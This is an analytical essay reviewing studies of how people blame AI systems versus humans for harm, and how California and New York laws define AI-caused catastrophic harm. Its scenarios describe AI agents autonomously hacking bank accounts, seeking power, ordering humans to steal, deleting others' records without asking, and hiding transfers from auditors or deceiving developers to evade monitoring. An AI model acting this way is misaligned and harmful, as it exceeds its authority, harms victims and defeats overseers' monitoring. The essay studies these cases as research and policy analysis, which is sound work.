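The study came out in spring 2025, over a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The most similar system on its list was AgentGPT, a program that splits a job into smaller tasks and carries them out. People rated its agency about as high as a chicken's, and they might well see more agency in today's agents.

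### When a human and a machine do the same thing

Ratings of a machine in the abstract may not predict how people react when it does something wrong. *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* (Shank and DeSanti, 2018) used seven real incidents, such as a beauty contest in which an AI judge chose mostly light-skinned winners. When the violation had occurred, only 43.5% of participants were sure there had been one. A violation made people judge the AI's actions as more wrong, but it didn't change their opinion of the organisation, the programmer or the users.

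That experiment had no human judge for comparison. *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing?* (Shank, DeSanti and Maninger, 2019) compared humans with AIs and found that when a human and an AI made a decision together, people faulted the AI less. They also faulted a human who was monitoring an AI less than a human who decided alone, so an AI's involvement seems to reduce the blame on the person supervising it.

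*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) makes a closer comparison. In its story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each of the 513 participants read one of the 12 versions.

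People thought the act was equally wrong whether a human, a robot or a company did it. They thought it was much worse if Jarvis knew about the pollution, and this held equally for the robot and the human. People also credited all three with similar knowledge and a similarly weak desire to pollute. In most versions they blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company, but they still blamed it a good deal when it knew.

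Jarvis doesn't need the water to be dirty, so the pollution is a foreseen side effect, like the ruin of the farms when the AI system diverts a river to cool its computers. The experiment suggests that people could hold such a system responsible if they believed it knew about the farms.

But readers blamed the robot *less* when the fertiliser made people ill than when it harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people start looking for a responsible human. If so, an AI would seem most guilty after a near miss, and people would stop seeing it as the culprit after a disaster. The evidence for this drop in blame is shaky, because each version had only about 43 readers, and the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't. There is firmer evidence that, after people fell ill, readers blamed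 the robot less than they blamed the human or the company.

People seem to react less strongly to discrimination by a machine than by a human. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2023), report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. They expected people to be less outraged at an algorithm than at a human because a machine seems to have no prejudiced motive. They report that people were also less likely to find the company legally liable when an algorithm was responsible.

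Bigman also worked on four studies that found nearly the opposite. In a conference poster, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report that 1,252 people thought algorithms were *more* motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. A poster deserves less weight than a full paper, but this one makes it harder to claim that people never see a bad motive in software.

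### Intentions for humans, outcomes for machines

In the broadest claim about these differences, *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports that people in over 80 randomised experiments judged humans more by their intentions and machines by the outcome.

Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes a model in which people's condemnation of a human depends on the harm multiplied by the perceived intention, while their condemnation of a machine depends on the harm alone. If someone rates two harms at 6 out of 10 each, and the intentions behind them at 2 and 8 (invented figures), the products are 12 and 48. The second act therefore seems much worse if a human did it, but the two acts seem equally bad if a machine did.

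If this is right, the agent that chose to steal should draw no more condemnation than a faulty payment system that loses the same amount. The first step in the chain would then not hold for the misaligned AI, because its intent would not add to the blame.

The same research suggests another reason AI harms could seem severe. Hidalgo (2021), in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*, says that when an action causes physical harm, people tend to see a machine as more harmful than a human who does the same thing. This judgment is close to perceived severity, and people can make it without thinking the machine is guilty. An official who reacts this way might worry more about a crash caused by an AI than about an identical one caused by a tired driver, even while seeing the AI as just equipment.

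The fertiliser study fits badly with Hidalgo's rule. What the robot knew made a large difference to how people judged it, and they blamed it less when the outcome was worse, whereas the rule would predict more blame. The two might be compatible if people rarely see intent in a machine unless they are told about it. Intent would then usually have little influence on how people judge machines, but Stuart and Kneer told about half of the participants who read about the robot that it knew about the pollution.

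### Why the studies disagree

Stuart and Kneer also review earlier comparisons of humans and machines. A few of them show how much the results vary.

| What the human or the AI did | How people judged the AI compared with the human |
|---|---|
| Diverted a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several | Its action seemed less wrong |
| Let the trolley kill several people | It received more blame |
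| Decided whether to launch a missile strike | The same action seemed equally wrong |
| Used racist assumptions to decide on a prisoner's parole | It received equal blame |
| Crashed a car | It received more blame, especially when the harm was greater |

Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of harm. A broken leg is the same injury whatever the driver was thinking, but people may not count an unfair hiring decision as sexism unless they can imagine a sexist motive. That would explain why Hidalgo found that machines seemed worse than humans when they caused physical harm, but reports in *Trusting machines versus humans we must understand the difference* that people rated human bias as slightly more harmful than machine bias. The kind of harm can't be the whole explanation, because people blamed the human and the machine equally for the racist parole decision.

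*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave a robot more blame and more credit when it behaved autonomously, even when that behaviour had contributed nothing directly to the task. People may therefore blame an agent that works alone for days more than a program that recommends a decision to a clerk, even if each causes the same loss.

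Researchers also ask different questions, some about cause and others about wrongness, blame or punishment. In the fertiliser study, people judged the robot's act to be as wrong as the human's but blamed the robot less. A researcher who asked only about wrongness would have concluded that people treat the two alike.

How responsible people think someone is can also differ from how much they punish that person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) describes an experiment with real money. People chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity, some after reading advice from a human or from GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish them, and each point spent took three from the person's earnings.

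Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing selfish people who had received no advice. The average was 4.35 for those who had followed selfish advice from a human and 4.33 for those who had followed selfish advice from GPT-4, which nobody in the experiment could punish. The AI's advice reduced punishment as much as a human's did, but participants held a person more responsible for following the AI than for following another human. They evidently held the AI adviser less responsible than the human one.

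Most comparisons between humans and machines also predate ChatGPT, so their participants had little experience of machines that can hold a conversation. Carro and Lagnado's 2026 experiments, which separate misuse from misalignment, apply more closely to the systems officials now have to consider.

### Can punishing a machine satisfy anyone?

Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate damage to build a case for punishing someone. That explanation is less convincing when the wrongdoer can't suffer.

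In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher used the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish someone for what a machine did, but nobody is a proper target. The developers may not have intended or foreseen the harm, and the machine can't suffer for it. Stuart and Kneer mention his worry that such gaps could lead people to look for scapegoats, or even to take the law into their own hands.

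One reply is that people already punish things without feelings. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who points out that corporations can be criminally liable although they aren't human. They also quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who argue that punishing one artificial agent could teach others a lesson, if those agents were intelligent enough to learn it.

The survey by Ladak and colleagues gives this reply some support. Respondents thought a corporation had little capacity to feel but rated its moral agency very high, so they don't seem to require feelings before they hold something responsible. But a fine costs a corporation's shareholders money, and its managers may lose their jobs, so people who want revenge on a company can picture someone who is worse off. They can't picture anyone like that if a developer deletes one copy of an agent and keeps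 selling the others.

People may also say that a machine deserves punishment without feeling satisfied when it is punished. Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to punish robots that looked more human, because those robots seemed more capable of thought and language. To test for satisfaction, researchers would have to measure whether people still wanted to blame someone after learning that the company had shut the robot down.

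Whether people see intentions and guilt in an AI could make the harm it causes seem more or less severe. People who see no point in building a case against software may have no reason to exaggerate the damage. Or they may blame the human developers instead, and exaggerate the damage to strengthen the case against the company.

### Giving the machine a name and a dog

How developers and journalists describe an AI influences how much mind people see in it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether seeing more mind in an AI changes who gets the blame. She collected her data in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

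In one experiment, participants read about an AI that unfairly put high-status people first in the queue for COVID-19 vaccines, or censored important news. For some of them, the AI was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes coffee, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. On a scale from 1 to 7, the humanlike AI scored 3.03 for fault and the plain one scored 2.36. Even the humanlike AI received about half as much blame as its programmers, who scored 6.13.

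The company did not benefit when the AI seemed human. It scored 6.04 when the AI seemed human and 5.63 when it didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants also felt no more threatened by the humanlike AI. People can therefore find an AI more blameworthy without finding it more frightening, and fear seems at least as likely as blame to influence officials' priorities.

In a later experiment, 101 people considered a case in which an AI showed violent videos to a three-year-old. This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility. The AI's share was 5.8% when Joo described it plainly, and 10.2% when she called it Tony and said it could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. The company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

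Joo takes this as a first sign that companies could use humanlike AI as a scapegoat. But the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so giving the AI more meant giving someone else less. Both differences were significant only on a test that looked for an effect in one direction. In the earlier experiment, where participants could blame everyone as much as they liked, the company's blame had not fallen, so the evidence for scapegoating is weak.

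Joo also asked how much harm the videos had done, and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. This is one of the few results that bear directly on whether blaming an AI makes the damage seem worse, and it does not support that idea. It is not strong evidence against the idea either, because the description moved only about four percentage points of responsibility to the AI, and any effect of such a small shift on perceived severity might be too small to detect with 101 people.

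### The dispute over "scheming"

AI safety researchers often use the word "scheming" for an AI system that covertly pursues goals its developers did not want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues argue that such words go beyond the evidence. They compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and saw human abilities in animals that may not have had them. Shevlin and Halina warned in 2019 that psychological vocabulary could invite "premature conclusions of ethical or legal significance" (quoted in Stuart and Kneer).

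The objection is fair when the evidence is a single striking transcript. Suppose an agent moves money and the transfers don't appear in its log. The omission could be a plan to deceive the auditors or a bug, and calling it scheming assumes the first before anyone has investigated.

Defenders of such language can reply that a system may pursue a goal without feeling anything. Researchers could run the agent a hundred times with an auditor reading the log and a hundred times without one. If it hid the transfers almost only when the auditor was there, that would be good evidence that the hiding served the theft. The researchers could say so without claiming that the agent felt greed, guilt or fear of being caught.

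Stuart and Kneer explain that saying a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes is much simpler than describing its circuits, and usually predicts correctly what the car will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. An official deciding how to contain an agent may need only a good prediction of what it will do.

Readers may not take such words as shorthand. When a researcher uses "scheming" to mean only a pattern of behaviour, a minister may still picture a mind with a plan. After the fertiliser story, Stuart and Kneer asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" it in quotation marks, had information about it, or was aware of it. If people had meant the robot's knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but they didn't treat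 it any differently from the human.

Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Swiderska and Küster in which people saw less mind in robots that acted malevolently than in robots that acted kindly, just as they do with cruel humans. A word that makes an AI sound wicked could therefore also make it seem more mindless, and people who see it that way may look for a human to blame.

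## Who is blamed when an AI does the harm by itself?

Carro and Lagnado ran five experiments on a case similar to that of the man who asked an AI agent for money and whose agent committed a theft. They recruited adults online in the UK and the US and told them about a break-in at the fictional Zonda National Bank, which cost the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen them. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. Each party was rated on its own scale, so participants could blame the AI heavily without blaming the user any less.

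### A request for quick money

In Study 1, 50 people read about Henry Brown, an ordinary user who asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He mentions neither banks nor crime. The system weighs several options, decides that hacking into people's accounts is the best one, and takes the money. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Henry's at 45. They also saw the AI as more of a cause of the losses than Henry (80 vs. 42) and better able to foresee them (68 vs. 38).

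These ratings are high for a machine, given how little agency Ladak and colleagues' respondents saw in AI systems. The wording probably explains much of the difference, because readers were told as fact that the system "took the initiative" and chose the crime "autonomously". After a real theft, the developer might say that the software had malfunctioned, and it could take months for anyone to find out otherwise.

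Study 2 compared three versions of the theft. In the first, Henry tells the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank, which makes it a case of misuse. The second repeats Study 1 almost exactly. In the third, Henry tells the AI about his political projects and his hope of raising money for a campaign, but doesn't ask it to do anything. The AI then starts seeking power, works out that money would bring influence, and robs the bank.

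Study 3 swapped the roles. In one version, a "rogue" AI orders Henry to break into the accounts, and he obeys. In the other, the AI only tells him to make money quickly, and he decides to rob the bank. The table gives the average blame in both studies.

| Who chose to rob the bank | Blame for Henry | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry, who orders the AI to do it | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The AI, after Henry asks for money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
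| The AI, after Henry asks for nothing | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI, which orders Henry to do it | 87.1 | 57.3 |
| Henry, after the AI asks for money | 93.9 | 25.9 |

The AI does the same hacking in the first three rows, but it gets about 26 points more blame for choosing the crime than for obeying orders. This fits the idea that people hold a machine's intentions against it. But Henry also changed between the first two versions, from a criminal to someone with an innocent request. Readers who wanted to blame a thief could blame Henry in the first row but only the AI in the second, which may explain part of the difference.

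Participants blamed the power-seeking AI no more than the one that chose to steal because its user wanted money. This is surprising if people react to AI systems as they do to humans, because a man who robs a bank to gain power sounds worse than one who does it to please his employer. With just over 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference of about 10 points. The story is also vague about whose influence the AI wanted to increase, so some readers may not have realised that it was acting for itself.

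Henry's score in the third row is odd, since all he did was talk about his plans. The average of 49 mostly reflects disagreement among readers rather than indecision. The standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary) was 35, compared with about 29 if the ratings had been spread evenly from 0 to 100, so many readers put him near one end of the scale or the other. Some may have taken his talk about raising funds as a hint, and others may think that whoever is using a system is responsible for what it does.

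### Less blame than a human thief

When Henry decides to rob the bank, people rate his blame at 93.9. They rate the AI's blame at 73.7 for the same decision after the same instruction. So people do blame the AI, but less than a man who does the same thing.

Readers also agreed much more about Henry than about the AI. The standard deviation was 11 for him and 28 for the AI, so nearly everyone put him close to the top of the scale, while a fair number gave the AI very little blame. Officials may be similarly divided about the AI, and the national security specialists who denied that AI has any volition would presumably have given it low scores.

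The gap is wider when the thief is following orders. Henry gets 87 for obeying the AI, while the AI gets 47 for obeying Henry. Carro and Lagnado compare this with an earlier study by Cheung and colleagues, in which one human told another to do something harmful. People in that study generally saw the one who acted as more of a cause than the one who gave the order. When an AI carries out the act, people see the human who gave the order as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that people think a human could have refused, while an AI under instruction is more like a tool.

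Some of the blame that an AI avoids may go to whoever gave the instruction. The AI thief got 20 points less than the human thief, but Henry got 24 points more for innocently asking the AI to make money (49.7) than the AI got for making the same request of him (25.9). The two parties' combined scores were therefore similar, at about 123 when the AI chose to steal and 120 when Henry did. Nothing in the design forced these totals to match, and their closeness may be a coincidence.

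A misaligned AI might also do harm by working through people. In the fourth row, the rogue AI thought of the crime, ordered it and wanted the money for its own political campaign. Readers gave it 57, less than the 74 it got for stealing the money itself and much less than the 87 they gave Henry for following its orders. If officials react in the same way, a bank attack that an AI persuaded someone to carry out could easily look to them like ordinary crime.

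All these comparisons between Henry and the AI as thieves are between Study 2 and Study 3. Carro and Lagnado ran the two studies separately, so participants were not randomly assigned between them, and those in Study 3 were about seven years older on average. These differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 20 and 40 points. The AI that chose to steal also scored between 68 and 78, well below 94, in every study that treated it as a single system.

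### A developer that cut corners

Study 4 added the company that made the AI. In the misuse version, the developer knew from its own tests that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where the AI chose to steal, the developer had not done enough security testing, and experts said it could have anticipated the failure with proper tests. Henry behaved worse in this version than before, because he made his request and then went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to supervise the system.

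| | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the theft; the developer ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| The AI chooses the theft; the developer did too little testing | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

In the second row, the developer gets the most blame, and the difference between the developer and the AI is statistically significant. Carro and Lagnado describe the AI in this version as significantly more blameworthy, but their figures support that only in comparison with Henry.

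The careless developer was blamed almost as much (82) as the criminal who ordered a theft (87.5). If blame makes a loss seem larger, as Ames and Fiske believe, the AI's theft should seem almost as bad as the criminal's, even though the human at fault was merely careless. So it would be hard to argue that officials neglect misalignment because there is nobody to blame. But readers knew for certain that this developer was negligent. These experiments have not yet included a developer that tested its system thoroughly and still missed the problem. Such a company might get much less blame, which could leave the AI as the only plausible culprit.

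Readers blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored alarming test results or had failed to look for them. They thought the company with the test results was better able to foresee the losses (81 against 62), but they didn't see it as more of a cause, although knowledge has that effect when people are judged. The comparison is imperfect because the story about the company that knew of the danger also included a criminal. Even so, the results don't suggest that a developer can avoid blame by not testing.

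Henry's blame for his innocent request fell from 49.7 to 36.4 when the story included the developer, even though he had now also neglected to supervise the AI. The AI's score barely changed. In the misuse version, including the developer made no difference to how much people blamed Henry, but they rated the chance of the losses happening without him at 59 out of 100, up from 24 in Study 2. They apparently thought that someone else would have misused a system that was good at attacking banks.

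In Study 5, Carro and Lagnado removed the developer and split the AI into two parts. A language model interprets Henry's request and plans the theft, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources collects people's login details and moves the money. When Henry had ordered the theft, the two parts got about the same blame (48 and 50). When he had only asked for money, the tool got 79 and the model 70. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100.

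If blame follows intent, people should have blamed the model more than the tool, because the model made the plan and directed the tool. They may have wanted to blame whatever was closest to the missing money. The word "autonomously" in the description may also have misled them by suggesting that the tool had some choice. One company may train a model and another may build it into an agent, so both have a reason to care which part the public blames.

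Henry's blame fell again, to 28. Participants could have given everyone 100, yet they blamed a user who made an innocent request less the more others there were to blame. But when the user had ordered the theft, his blame stayed between 87 and 93 however many others were involved.

These figures give little support to the idea that companies could use their AI as a scapegoat. People blamed the AI about 19 points more when it chose to steal than when it obeyed orders, but they did not blame the developer any less.

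### When the AI can't be at fault

An AI is not a legal person and can't be a defendant, so a court has to blame someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for a $100,000 loss. Each juror read two of four stories. They first divided all of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that made and ran the AI, and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not bear any fault, and divided it again among the other three.

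The story closest to misalignment is about two neighbours who share a server. One owns a restaurant and asks an AI to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server is full, assumes order records more than a week old are no longer needed, and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the neighbour's electronics shop. In about 37% of the verdicts on this story, jurors gave the AI some of the fault. One juror gave it 65% of the fault and thought it should have checked with someone first. Another gave it 35%, but pointed out that the AI could delete files only because the company's settings let it.

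Across all four stories, 36% of the jurors who passed the attention checks for both of their stories blamed the AI in at least one of them. Most never blamed it, whereas Carro and Lagnado's readers gave an average of 74 to an AI that chose to steal. One likely reason is that Nguyen and colleagues' AI made a careless assumption rather than choosing to commit a crime, which would suggest that intent matters when people judge machines. But Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had also passed a short course on what counts as legal fault, all had a university degree, and could blame the AI only by blaming someone else less. Any of these could have lowered the AI's share.

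Jurors' views about the minds of everyday AI systems were at most weakly correlated with how much fault they gave the AI (0.12 for agency and 0.11 for experience). People can evidently blame a machine without believing it has much of a mind.

Nguyen and colleagues compared each juror's second verdict with the first to see where the AI's share of the fault went. In one story, an author emailed an unpublished novel to a friend, the friend uploaded it to an AI for feedback, and the AI later reproduced long passages for strangers. Three jurors happened to divide the fault the same way, giving 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the friend and 15% to the AI.

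When the AI was no longer an option, the first juror gave its whole 15% to the company. The second kept everyone else's fault in proportion, which means dividing each share by the 85% that remained:

new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

This gives the company 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%, the friend 41% and the author 12%. The third juror gave the author 25%, the company 30% and the friend 45%, so the company's share was smaller than when part of the fault was assigned to the AI. Under the common rule that victims lose compensation in proportion to their own fault, the author's payment would fall from $90,000 to $75,000.

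Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of blame to the victim or the user "leakage". In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share leaked. That figure assumes that the company should take all of the AI's fault, which not everyone will accept. If the AI's fault should instead be divided among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, leakage occurred in only 27% of verdicts. Even that may be slightly too high, because some people would have changed their minds anyway, and no group gave a second verdict with the AI still on the list for comparison.

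When the 27% ruled out blaming the machine, the extra blame went more often than not to the person using the AI, rather than simply to its maker. In about half of these verdicts, at least some of it went to the person who had lost the money. An official who refuses on principle to blame software might therefore blame a careless customer instead, and see little reason to regulate the developer.

The last part of the experiment bears on Ames and Fiske's idea that people bend the facts to punish someone. Nguyen and colleagues told some jurors about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on who pays. Under one of these, a company with at least 51% of the fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed. Jurors eager to make a company pay could therefore do so by slightly raising its share of the fault. Jurors crossed one of these thresholds in only 10 of 258 verdicts,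 compared with 3 of 131 when they had not been told about the rules.

One juror who did cross the threshold raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%. The juror explained this by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. Alicke's theory of blame validation describes this kind of reasoning, which was rare here. Most jurors may have wanted to stay consistent, since they could see their earlier answers. They were also dividing up fault for a fixed loss, so they could not exaggerate the damage.

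### Sharing a mistake with a machine

In the bank-hacking stories, it is clear who did what. This is less clear in offices, and *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) looked at mistakes that nobody could trace to one member of a team. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a bank employee who handles loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then finds that the pair has done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants moved a slider between the two partners to show who they thought was responsible.

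In four studies, participants held an employee more responsible for an error when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was a human. In one study, the employee's share of responsibility for a filing error averaged 65 out of 100 with an AI partner and 54 with a human one. The difference ranged from 7 to 14 points across the studies, and it appeared even when participants imagined that they were the employee and so had a reason to blame the machine.

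"More responsible" here means more responsible than with a human partner, and the employee did not always get most of the responsibility. In the first study, people gave themselves 48 points when they imagined working with an AI, leaving slightly more than half to the AI, but only 41 when they imagined working with a human colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see the AI as less free to act. The AI's presence added about 12 points to the responsibility people assigned to the employee, and differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 of them. This analysis has the same weakness as Ames and Fiske's, because the researchers did not vary perceived autonomy directly. How much mind people saw in the AI did not explain the effect, which is consistent with the weak correlations among the mock jurors.

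This differs from Carro and Lagnado's finding that readers blamed the AI more than the user, probably because of what people knew in each study. Carro and Lagnado's readers knew that the AI had chosen to steal, while Nyilasy and colleagues' participants did not know which partner had made the mistake, and many assumed that the human was in charge. Awad and colleagues, whose work Nguyen and colleagues review, similarly found that when a human driver and an automated one shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

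The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a system he or she barely controls, just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash. Officials may therefore first hear about an AI incident as an employee's failure to supervise a system, while the cause is still unclear. Evidence that the AI chose to do harm could arrive weeks later, after they have decided what kind of problem it is.

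### The size of the loss

None of these three projects measured how bad people thought the harm was. The bank in Carro and Lagnado's scenario lost millions of dollars in every version, and the victims in Nguyen and colleagues' scenario always lost $100,000, so both teams could easily have tested whether the same loss seemed larger when an AI had chosen to cause it. Nyilasy and colleagues compared a serious offence, falsifying clients' finances so that the clients borrowed more than they could repay, with putting the wrong numbers on files. The employee's share of responsibility was about the same for both. But they asked about harm only to check that participants remembered which of the two had happened.

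The results therefore support the first claim in the chain, that intent raises blame, though the effect is smaller for an AI than for a human. They are not evidence for or against the second claim, that blame makes a loss seem larger. The nearest evidence on that is still Joo's small experiment with the violent videos, which found no such effect.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment with questions closer to policy. The experiment presented Americans with a hypothetical assistant called Corion, varied whether it was autonomous, and measured how threatened people felt by AI and whether they wanted to ban advanced forms of it. The threat measure is called "Perceived Harm", but it concerns what AI might do, not the size of any damage already done. Someone could support a ban out of fear of an autonomous assistant without blaming it for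 anything.

Carro and Lagnado also report some numbers inconsistently. They recruited 159 people for Study 2 but list 162 in the final sample, and some of the tests in Study 3 imply more participants than the paper lists. Errors of this size could not produce the large gaps between Henry and the AI, and other researchers can check the numbers against the published data. The smaller differences, such as the one between the language model and the tool, deserve more caution.

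It is less clear how far the results apply to officials and to graver harms. Nobody took part as an official, and nobody in these stories died because of what an AI chose to do. An official may feel quite differently about an AI whose decision killed people than about one that harmed bank customers, who can be refunded. Hidalgo's work suggests that people might blame the AI more if it caused deaths, while Stuart and Kneer's fertiliser study suggests that they might blame it less and the company that built it more.

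## How do laws and official documents say who does the harm?

Readers of the bank-hacking stories could blame an AI for a theft. Legislators can write laws that describe an AI as doing the harm, even though they can't fine it or send it to prison. California and New York have both written such laws, which place the duties on the companies that build the systems.

### Murder, if a human had done it

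California's SB 53, a law of September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, has the full definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

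- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The weapon case presumably involves a person who wants to use the weapon, while in the other two cases only the AI acts.

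New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now has almost exactly the same definition, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* shows. The version New York enacted in December 2025 instead used the term "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an AI's unsupervised conduct counted if a human who did the same would be committing a crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". Legislators repealed that text in 2026 through the amendments in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

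The old wording raised an awkward question, because intent and recklessness are states of mind. The new wording leaves out those words but doesn't avoid the question, since theft also depends on what someone meant to do. A man who takes the wrong umbrella home by mistake hasn't stolen it. To decide whether an AI's bank transfers would be theft if a human had made them, a regulator has to imagine a human making the same transfers and then decide what that human knew and wanted. Neither state's definition explains how to do this. The regulator could infer a purpose from the agent's records, for example if they showed that it had compared several options and picked hacking. Or the regulator could ask only whether the account holders had agreed to the transfers, which would treat the agent much like a faulty machine. (Cyberattacks avoid the problem, because the definition covers them without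 any comparison to a human.)

The phrase "if the conduct had been committed by a human" lets legislators describe an AI in the terms they would use for a criminal, without deciding whether it can be guilty. The duty to act still falls on the developer, which must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes misleading statements, or breaks its own safety plan. A developer that did everything the law required would owe nothing under the act even if its model killed 60 people, though victims might have a claim under other laws.

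In both states, the rules on reporting incidents are stricter about deception by an AI than about theft or loss of control. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. But if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer may have to report it even if nobody was hurt, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

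The more practical explanation for legislators' concern with deception is that developers rely on tests and monitoring to find every other problem, so a model that can defeat those checks is dangerous whether or not it deserves blame. One could also argue that legislators were reacting to apparent guilt, since culprits deceive people.

### The bank losses at a larger scale

The theft of ten million pounds is far too small to count as catastrophic under either law. Suppose instead that each of the four weekends involved a frontier model and caused $2 billion in property losses. The table shows how the laws' shared definition would probably apply.

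| Cause of the loss | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| A criminal orders an AI agent to steal | Yes, if he leaves the agent to work alone. Probably not, if he supervises each step. |
| An AI agent steals without instructions to do so | Yes. It breaks into accounts without supervision, and a human who did this would be a thief. |
| Managers skip the tests and a fault loses the money | Probably not. A payment fault is neither a crime nor an escape from control. |
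| Competing agents cause a savings collapse | Probably not. Moving money to get better interest is legal. |

The definition fits a misaligned agent at least as well as it fits a criminal. Legislators who took only human wrongdoers seriously would probably not have written one that could miss a hacker who closely supervises his AI. Other laws already cover hackers, so this gap may not matter much in practice.

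The two losses that the laws leave out are the ones nobody intended, as one would expect if officials neglect dangers without a culprit. Legislators had heard about such dangers. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described "systemic risks" alongside malicious use and malfunctions. For example, finance and healthcare could fail widely if they all relied on a few flawed models. The law's list of catastrophic risks includes nothing similar, and neither state's law counts a fall in share prices as property damage.

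But SB 53 requires each developer to assess its own models, and those assessments would not have revealed the danger in the savings market. Legislators could have left out such risks for that reason, even if they considered them just as serious.

### Blaming the machine in court

Another California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Yet Maggy Krell, the state assemblywoman who wrote the bill, described AI as the wrongdoer when she said it had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" in her office's statement on the law, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

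Suppose the agent's victims sue both its developer and the man who asked it to make money. Neither can use the defence that the agent decided on the theft by itself. However, the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the theft, that something else caused the loss, or that another person or company was at fault. The bill analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 316* describes the existing rule, which makes people responsible for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A developer that took great care might therefore still win, and it is possible that nobody would have to pay the victims.

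Under AB 316, developers can also still present evidence that the user was careless. This can encourage the "leakage" of blame to users and victims that Nguyen and colleagues found among their mock jurors.

New York's RAISE Act does not prevent a large developer from arguing that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. "Factor" is vague, so a developer might try to apply it to the AI's own behaviour. The repealed version also protected developers when a human misused their model. They were responsible for the resulting harm only if their own activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm. That version had no equivalent protection for harm that an AI did by itself, so a developer could have had less responsibility when a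 human misused the model than when the AI acted alone.

### From safety to security

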